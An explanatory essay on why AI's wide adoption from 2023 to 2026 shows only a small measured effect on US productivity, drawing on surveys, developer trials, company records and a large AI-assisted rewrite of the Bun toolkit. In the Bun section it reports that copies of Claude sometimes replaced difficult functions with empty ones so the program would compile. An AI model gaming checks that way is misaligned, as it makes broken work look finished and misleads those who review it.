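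Peng's explanation for the delay is more useful than her dates. She estimates that each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment in software, data systems and reorganisation. Spending on reorganisation began to rise rapidly only in the mid-1990s, and the industries that redesigned their work most gained more than those that bought computers earliest or spent most on hardware. With AI, hardware investment is rising faster than it did at the same stage of the computer boom, while reorganisation appears slower than in the 1990s. The second comparison may be unfair to AI, because by the 1990s firms had already had PCs for a decade. Official statistics may also miss much of the spending. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible investment in 2026.

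### Shorter delays, and the limits of two cases

New technologies now reach users sooner than older ones did. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for newer ones. The blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) cites related research with average lags of 130 years for textile spindles (1779), 110 for ships (1788) and 29 for synthetic fibre (1931). *How do new technologies diffuse* extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and again found declining lags, which averaged 41 years.

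Part of the decline in adoption lags may be an artefact, since a technology from 1983 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 130 years. But the trend covers two centuries, and cheaper transport and communication probably contributed to it.

A shorter adoption lag does not necessarily bring productivity gains sooner. These studies date adoption from a technology's arrival in a country, and by that standard American factories adopted electricity almost at once. Rebuilding the factories around it took nearly four decades. The same research measures intensity of use separately and finds that, even after a technology has arrived, intensity in non-Western countries averages about half the Western level. AI has arrived quickly, but firms still have to reorganise around it.

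Whether the wait for productivity also shortened depends on where one starts counting for computers. The productivity surge that began in 1919 came about 36 years after the first factory motors. The boom that began in 1995 came about 14 years after the PC of 1981, but 24 years after the microprocessor and more than 40 after the first business computers of the early 1950s.

David and Wright cautioned against forecasting from the resemblance between electricity and computers. They thought history could justify patience with computers in the 1990s, but could not show that a surge had to follow or what path it would take. This caution applies even more strongly to AI, because economists chose these two cases knowing that both technologies had eventually raised productivity. A technology that never did so would have looked the same in its first two decades. Unlike a motor, AI might also help with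 the reorganisation itself, which could make both earlier delays poor guides.

The two cases suggest that gains should appear first where work has been reorganised around the new technology. Crocker could point to individual factories with 20 or 30% more output while the figures for all manufacturing showed no such gain, and the industries that gained most from computers were those that had redesigned their work. If AI is following the same course, firms that have reorganised around it should already be making larger gains than firms that merely bought it. If they aren't, the factory analogy gives little reason to expect a boom later.

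## The US economy from 2023 to 2026: wide use, small measured effect

American firms and workers have adopted AI quickly since 2023, and the AI lab Anthropic now earns more than $16 billion a quarter. But AI's effect on national productivity is still so small that economists disagree about whether it exists.

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) |
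| Firms using AI in any business function | – | about 18% (end of 2025) |
| People using generative AI for work | – | about 41% (November 2025) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | about $11.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) | $16.8 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Annual growth in output per worker | 1.22% (average, 2010 to 2026) | 2.17% (year to the second quarter of 2026) |

The first two rows come from a Census Bureau survey that asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The rows don't form a single series because the question changed, as *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) explains. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The bureau then asked about any business function, and the measured share jumped from about 10% to about 18%. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with ChatGPT might have answered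 no to the old question and yes to the new one. Most of the jump therefore reflects the wording, but use was also growing fast. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share measured by the old question rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. It also reports the figure for people using AI at work.

Other surveys put adoption by American firms much higher, at 43% in a World Bank survey and 78% in a survey of executives. The Census Bureau's headline figure of 18% gives every business equal weight regardless of size, and large firms use AI more. Executives may also be counting older kinds of machine learning as AI. The 18% and 78% figures can both be right, and neither measures how much work AI does.

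### What executives report

The most direct evidence of how deeply firms use AI, and what effect it has, comes from a survey of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain over those three years was 0.29%, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese news site @IT. Since 89% reported no effect, the other 11% must have averaged a modest gain of about 2.6%.

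The researchers revised the paper in October. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that 78% of all surveyed firms now use AI, and that executives estimate it added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The first version gave the same 78% figure for American firms alone. The estimated total gain over the past three years roughly doubled between versions, from 0.29% to about 0.6%, but the two versions may cover different countries. The Atlanta Fed's *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026) mentions a plan to bring in more central banks for the update.

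Executives know their own firms well, but they can't observe what sales would have been without AI. Some also approved the spending and have a reason to think it worked. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 other executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and could compare their opinions with measurements. In a later column, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze and colleagues conclude that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The figure of 0.2 points is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless some gains went unmeasured.

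### Laboratory revenue and national productivity

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the prospectus shows positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Bloomberg puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow growth for the company. That rate is about $67 billion a year. The computing commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that level, so Anthropic is betting that customers will use AI far more than they do now.

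Revenue measures what customers pay, and they may pay for experiments that come to nothing. Revenue is also still small relative to the economy. Even if every customer were American, $67 billion would be about 0.2% of annual US output, which exceeds $30 trillion. A laboratory's sales can therefore grow extremely fast for several years before they, or a benefit of similar size to its customers, are visible in national figures.

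National productivity has recently grown faster than usual. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper published in November, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find much clearer effects on investment and prices. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply, and the prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to push up headline inflation. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

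Alex Imas, an economist, reads the figures more favourably. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he argued that a large upward revision to the official data showed signs of gains from AI. The main difficulty for his view is timing, because the acceleration was already under way in September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked firms about AI and fewer than one in 25 was using it to produce anything. AI can therefore hardly have started the acceleration. It could still have helped to sustain it, but total output alone can't show whether it did.

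The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the best place to look for an early effect. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. The sector has 1.8% of American jobs but produces roughly 5% of output. Growth six percentage points above its average would therefore add about 0.3 points to national growth, nearly a third of the amount by which the whole economy beat its own average.

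That is a large contribution, but it may have little to do with AI helping people work better. The sector includes data centres, which need few staff. When a company fills a new building with chips and rents them out, output per worker rises even if the customers gain nothing. One year is also a short period for a sector whose productivity was already growing quickly. To separate the effect of using AI from that of renting out chips, statisticians would have to compare data centres with publishers and broadcasters, which mostly buy AI.

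### Jobs and the dispute over young workers

Employment figures show little overall effect. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The results were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms were using AI. Because these figures count firms, a few large employers could be cutting many jobs without changing the percentages much, but Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes. The executives in the NBER survey also report a net effect close to zero. In the first version, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

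Young workers may be an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimate that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The cause is disputed, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back, which hurt young programmers before AI could do much of their work. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm controls for shocks that hit the whole firm, but not for a slump in demand for programmers specifically. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe its effect on the overall labour market as small and mixed. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

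### Acemoglu's calculation

A technology can save many people time and still barely change the national total. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the arithmetic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a standard result in growth accounting. When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the task's share of the economy multiplied by the proportional fall in its cost:

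gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves around 27% of the labour in a task it helps with. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the cost of the task falls by 14.4%. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

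Both inputs date from the period of much weaker models. In OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the company reports that frontier models could do about 70% of the professional tasks in its GDPval test to the level of an industry expert. Performance in a test is not the same as profitable use, but one can substitute 70% for Acemoglu's 23% as an optimistic case:

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
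|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI is profitable for 70% of the tasks it can help with | 13.9% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| AI is profitable for all of them | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI helps with 40% of all tasks and halves the labour in each | 40% | 26.8% | 10.7% |

The second case adds only about 0.2 points a year, which ordinary swings in productivity growth would hide. Only the last case would be obvious in national statistics, and it requires AI to spread to far more work and save much more labour each time it is used.

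The executives' estimates suggest that Acemoglu was wrong mainly about speed. A gain of 0.2 points a year over three years comes to 0.6%, almost as much as he expected in ten. At the cost saving he assumed, a 0.6% gain implies that AI already affects about 4% of tasks, or only 2% using the survey's first figure of 0.29%. The executives' forecast of 0.6 points a year for the next three years would require AI to affect a further 12.5% of tasks. The comparison is loose, because the executives estimated output per worker in several countries and Acemoglu estimated American total factor productivity.

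The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Baslandze and colleagues find that gains come mainly through innovation and higher demand, and less through cutting costs. Acemoglu's formula leaves out the gains from using AI to design new products or speed up scientific research. Economists such as Brynjolfsson expect much larger gains than Acemoglu does, mainly because they include these benefits, which are hard to forecast.

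### The capability overhang and Benedict Evans's reply

OpenAI attributes the small effect to people using only a fraction of what its models can do. Its January 2026 report measures this "capability overhang" by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working through a problem. Among people paying for the same ChatGPT Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median user. Even among people who use the version for large companies every month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

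The sevenfold ratio shows that use is uneven, but it doesn't measure the distance between use and capability. The ratio would still be seven if every customer doubled their use, and it might be seven even if every customer used the models as fully as possible, because some jobs, such as engineering, involve more hard problems than others, such as floristry. A user can also use many tokens on a question that isn't worth answering. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy, and considers it an underestimate. A survey of 9,000 workers is better evidence for OpenAI's claim. Workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time, though people whose work is better suited to AI would choose those features anyway.

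Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thinks the term is an excuse for weak demand. He calls it "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (quoted in Willison, 2026), meaning that OpenAI hasn't found a product that enough people clearly want. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the life of someone who opens it twice a week and can't think of a use for it on an ordinary day. OpenAI would say this person needs training, but Evans would say the company has to build something the person needs.

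Evans's objection is persuasive for casual users, and OpenAI has many of them, since by his account at least 90% of its users pay nothing. It applies less well to firms, because Anthropic's revenue would not have grown by 45% in three months if customers could find no use for its models. Training could help test the two views, since it should raise use permanently if people lack skill but only temporarily if they lack a need.

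### Five explanations for the small effect

*Shallow use* is the explanation with the most direct support. The executives in the first NBER survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week, and 28% of them never used it. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" and find that most firms mainly buy subscriptions. Firms that use AI agents, which can take actions on a computer, rarely let them act freely. Only 2% of executives would let agents run routine work on their own, according to research reported in PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026). A tool that people use for 4% of their time can't transform output unless its effect in that time is extraordinary. But shallow use is only a partial explanation, because it has causes that also need explaining.

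One possible cause is *unreliable output*, because small differences in reliability can decide whether AI saves any time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the worker spends five minutes writing instructions and 15 minutes checking the answer, and has to redo the task by hand in one case out of three. The average time is 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If checking takes 30 minutes and half the answers fail, the average rises to 65 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that quality can stagnate or worsen when a task falls outside what the model does well, or when people rely on it too much. In October, OpenAI's own agents failed more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. Fear of errors also stops firms from trying AI. In an interview for *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby of the consulting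 firm AlixPartners describes firms that halt any activity for which they might be liable.

Unreliability can't be the whole explanation either, since models have improved greatly since 2023 and the measured effect has stayed small. Many firms have not yet reorganised their work. Peck describes executives who see no result for the company, even though individual employees tell them AI has made their own work more productive. Programmers write code faster, for example, but the company takes as long as before to decide what to do with it. In October, a survey by the Wharton business school found that only 20% of departments had fully transformed their workflows, according to Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem*. Anthropic's prospectus lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth, although a company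 selling AI has reason to prefer that explanation to a defect in its product.

If reorganisation matters as much for AI as it did for electricity and computers, firms that have reorganised more should already be gaining more. A study by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarised by the think tank ITIF, gives some support for this. Over the six years from 2018 to 2024, sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more, and total factor productivity by 7.5 points more, at firms whose share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms). These gains are far larger than any the executives report. But most of the period came before generative AI was widely used, and firms that were already doing well could better afford to hire AI specialists. The study also counts specialists, whom a firm can hire without reorganising its work.

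*Poor measurement* could conceal gains in several ways. Official accounts miss much of what firms spend on reorganisation, which is the J-curve problem. Survey evidence from the Atlanta Fed puts AI-related intangible investment at about $280 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.9% of US output. If this investment grew from almost nothing in 2023 and statisticians missed all of it, measured growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is the most this omission could explain, and it doesn't prove that the investment was useful. Sales per employee, the measure in the NBER survey, may also miss gains. When competing firms all cut their costs and lower their prices, customers benefit but sales per employee stay flat. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that managers mention AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, but they may do so because investors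 like to hear about it.

The last explanation is that *spending and gains are concentrated in a few firms*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500 index. Revenue per worker and profit margins have risen among the seven and stayed flat among the rest, and he concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". However, his comparison mixes gains from selling AI technology with gains from using it. Nvidia earns more per worker because it sells chips to companies that build AI, which doesn't show whether using AI makes anyone more productive. Competition could also keep revenue per worker flat at the other 493 by passing their savings on to customers.

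Large firms are nevertheless pulling ahead in use. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that the share of organisations using agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion of revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Spending may already exceed the benefit at a typical firm. In the revised NBER survey, a group of American executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. The United States produces roughly $190,000 per worker, so a 0.6% gain is worth about $1,100. This fits Slok's report that companies outside technology have begun to treat AI as a cost to control, but the same shortfall would appear if firms were investing now for later gains.

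The explanations overlap, and national statistics can't distinguish them. Researchers would need data on the same firms over several years:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow use | Hours of AI use per worker | Output rises steadily with hours of use |
| Unreliable output | Time spent checking and redoing AI's work | Output jumps when a firm gets a better model and changes nothing else |
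| Reorganisation not yet done | Spending on training and redesign | Among firms with equal hours of use, those that redesigned their work gain more |
| Poor measurement | Direct counts, such as insurance claims settled, and prices | Counts per worker rise while official productivity doesn't |
| Concentration | Results for each firm, with sellers of AI kept apart | A few users gain a great deal and the median user gains nothing |

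Few firms collect such data even for themselves. In the Wharton survey, 40% of managers whose departments measure returns on AI track hours saved, but only 27% track new revenue from AI. Saved hours raise productivity only if the worker produces something else with them or the firm pays for fewer hours. Government researchers have begun to link AI use to output by state and industry in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, but they measure use in 2025 and 2026 and economic performance from 2016 to 2024. A link could mean that industries already growing bought more AI.

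## Software development: the fastest adopter

Programmers took up AI sooner than most other workers and use it more heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used it every day in 2026. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs et al., 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Software development also leaves unusually complete records. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, logs every change, so researchers can trace a gain in speed from writing code to releasing it to users, which they can't do with national statistics.

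### Why software came first

Computers can check much of a programmer's work. Programmers write automated tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. An AI agent can therefore write code, run the tests, read the errors and try again a hundred times without asking anyone. A marketing plan can't be tried out a hundred times overnight. AI developers can also use automated tests to train their models.

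Mistakes in software are usually easy to undo. Programmers save their work in *commits*, bundles of changes that they can reverse later, so a bad change may waste only minutes. Some mistakes can't be reversed, such as leaking customer data. Legal barriers are also rare. Apart from special cases such as aircraft controls and medical devices, anyone may write and sell software without a licence, and an employer can decide alone to let an AI write it. The people who build AI models are programmers themselves, so they quickly notice when a coding tool fails and have good reason to fix it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) adds that code is highly structured and that AI developers had large amounts of it for training.

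Programmers can therefore start using a new model the day it is released. If AI's effect on software is still much smaller than its ability to write code would suggest, a lack of permission can't be the reason.

### METR's trials: slower, but convinced they were faster

Early experiments had conflicting results on whether AI saved programmers time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR instead had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks from their own work, in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers decided at random whether a developer could use AI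 on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so it may have been slight. The models tested are also long out of date, and developers who know a project well have less to gain from help than newcomers do. The misjudgement matters more today than the slowdown, because it is a reason to distrust any programmer's own estimate of how much time AI saves.

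In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI. The new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

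The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks and people that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the measured one, though it is hard to say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. Even the developer who gained most was only 25% faster. AI may speed up the tasks that developers held back by more than this, but their reluctance to work without AI doesn't show that it made them faster, because developers in the original trial also liked using AI even though it slowed them down.

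Self-reports are far more optimistic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The 2025 estimate falls within the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value isn't the same as speed, but METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

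### A company that doubled its output, and its reviewers' load

Company records avoid both problems, since they don't depend on anyone's memory or require anyone to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The officer chose to measure productivity by counting merged *pull requests*, which are finished changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the main program. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

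The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 a month submitted in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked somewhat more, but extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose about twentyfold in nine months to $856 per developer per month.

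To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. By April 2026 the gain had reached 46% in the researchers' preferred estimate. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across the whole company, which may or may not be due to AI. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the gain ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and neither of the two lowest figures was statistically significant at the 5% level.

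Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI because it had many new projects and set no limit on AI spending. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

More code also meant more to review. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

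| Share of pull requests | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no human looked at rose roughly ninefold. The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks catch only faults that somebody notices soon, so they would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to change in two years.

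### From code to releases and users

Demirer and colleagues followed the gains further with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier and compared their output over the next 30 weeks. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; supervised agents, which write code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a pull request.

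| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

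The gain shrinks from more than sixteenfold in lines of code to 180% in commits and 30% in releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use. Lines of code exaggerate the gain because AI writes longer code than people do, but commits and releases don't have this problem. The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe any one developer.

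People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, in which case their output would rise even if the tool didn't help. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, they would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

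Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. New releases rose or stopped falling on Google's app store and among Chrome browser extensions, but total downloads of new products didn't grow.

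The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be very valuable even with only 50 users. The app store data are good evidence that AI has not yet produced many popular new products, but we can't conclude much from them about its other effects.

Demirer and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about why the gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose with each developer's accumulated use, which suggests that developers improve with practice. But among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, Demirer and colleagues found that gains were flat for months, then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which points to better models. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two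 explanations, because the company's use of AI was climbing steeply whenever a new model came out. If better models explain the growth, firms can gain by waiting, but if practice does, those that start late will stay behind for a while.

### Amdahl's law

Some of the loss along the chain is simple arithmetic. Computer engineers use *Amdahl's law* to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

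1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. The 30% share is plausible but not well established. Dubach (2026), on a personal blog, puts coding at 25 to 35% of the work.

| Change | Coding | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 hours | 70 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
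| Coding ten times faster | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Everything else twice as fast | 30 | 35 | 65 | 1.54 |
| Coding ten times faster, everything else twice | 3 | 35 | 38 | 2.63 |

Making coding ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.37, and even infinitely fast coding would speed it up by only 1.43. Doubling the speed of everything else helps more than either. A *bottleneck task* is a step that AI hasn't sped up and that limits the whole job in this way.

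Amdahl's law assumes that each feature needs the same work as before and that people can move freely from coding to the other tasks. In practice a good coder may be a poor judge of what customers want. Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each stage combines what the previous stage supplies with human effort that stays fixed. If the previous stage supplies A times as much, output rises by a factor of

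(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly output depends on what the previous stage supplies, and σ is how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. With σ this low, extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 times as many files, and applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.51 and 1.10. If A were infinite, releases would rise by only about 9%. On these assumptions, the programmers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 already had nearly all the benefit that faster typing could bring. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it exaggerates the limit, because a programmer who saves time on coding can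 spend it on later stages.

### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The law also implies that a project with few bottleneck tasks could speed up enormously. One such project was Jarred Sumner's rewrite, in May 2026, of Bun, the toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, which is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that rules out many such errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recounts that he thought this would take a small team a full year, during which it could do nothing else, but that he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

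Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code, then tried the method on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others, which saw only the finished change, looked for reasons it was wrong. At its fastest, the system produced 1,300 lines a minute. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The translated code did not work yet, and the copies of Claude spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and getting Bun's existing tests to pass.

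Sumner had to step in when copies undid each other's work or replaced difficult functions with empty ones so that the program would compile. He usually corrected the instructions instead of the code.

Few projects are like this one. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, so nobody had to decide what it should do. Bun already had tests with about a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. Sumner had known the code from the start and could approve the result without persuading a committee. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had early access to a model that outsiders couldn't use and a reason to present it favorably. A hospital that wants a new booking system has no finished version to copy and no comparable tests. Its doctors, receptionists and accountants would first have to agree on what they want.

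Even Bun's Rust port took longer than 11 days to reach ordinary users. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the first stable release to use the Rust code, *Bun 1.4*, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port was finished. The release also included many new features, so the port alone may not explain the wait. But translating the code took about 2% of the time between the start of the port and its stable release.

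### Agents as reviewers, testers and planners

The figures for autocomplete apply to development in which people do everything except write the code. Agents now also review changes, run tests and draw up plans, and each stage they take over removes a bottleneck.

Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that this is happening. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, twice as much as autocomplete did, and autonomous agents raised pull requests far more than their effect on lines of code would predict. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewed most changes by April 2026 without any rise in the share that developers reversed. The Bun port relied almost entirely on AI review, and outside users have begun to confirm the port's quality. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version, and reports that the Rust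 version passed tests for the same faults.

But agents have not removed the human bottleneck at most companies. At the one He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval, even after allowing for their size. The gain in releases is also less solid than the average suggests. Claude Code users published 29% more, but the effects for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent were close to zero. These tools attract different kinds of programmers, so the comparison doesn't show that one tool is better. The figures on releases come from developers who had been using agents for about half a year by May 2026 at the latest, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

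The evidence is weakest for planning. In the Bun port, Claude planned the translation in detail, but Sumner chose the goal and the old program served as the specification. Automated tests also can't check decisions about what to build, and METR's latest results show that models are still much weaker at work that can't be checked this way than at coding.

If agents did take over planning, the next limit would be users' time to discover new apps, which more capable coding agents can't increase. But agents can improve software that people already use, as when Sumner made Bun more reliable. Counts of releases and new apps miss most of that benefit, so they probably understate what AI has done for software, though nobody has measured by how much.

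## Radiology and prescribing: who may make a medical decision

A programmer can start using a new model the day it is released, but a hospital needs permission from several authorities before it can let AI make a medical decision. The best-known case is radiology, the branch of medicine in which doctors read X-rays and other scans.

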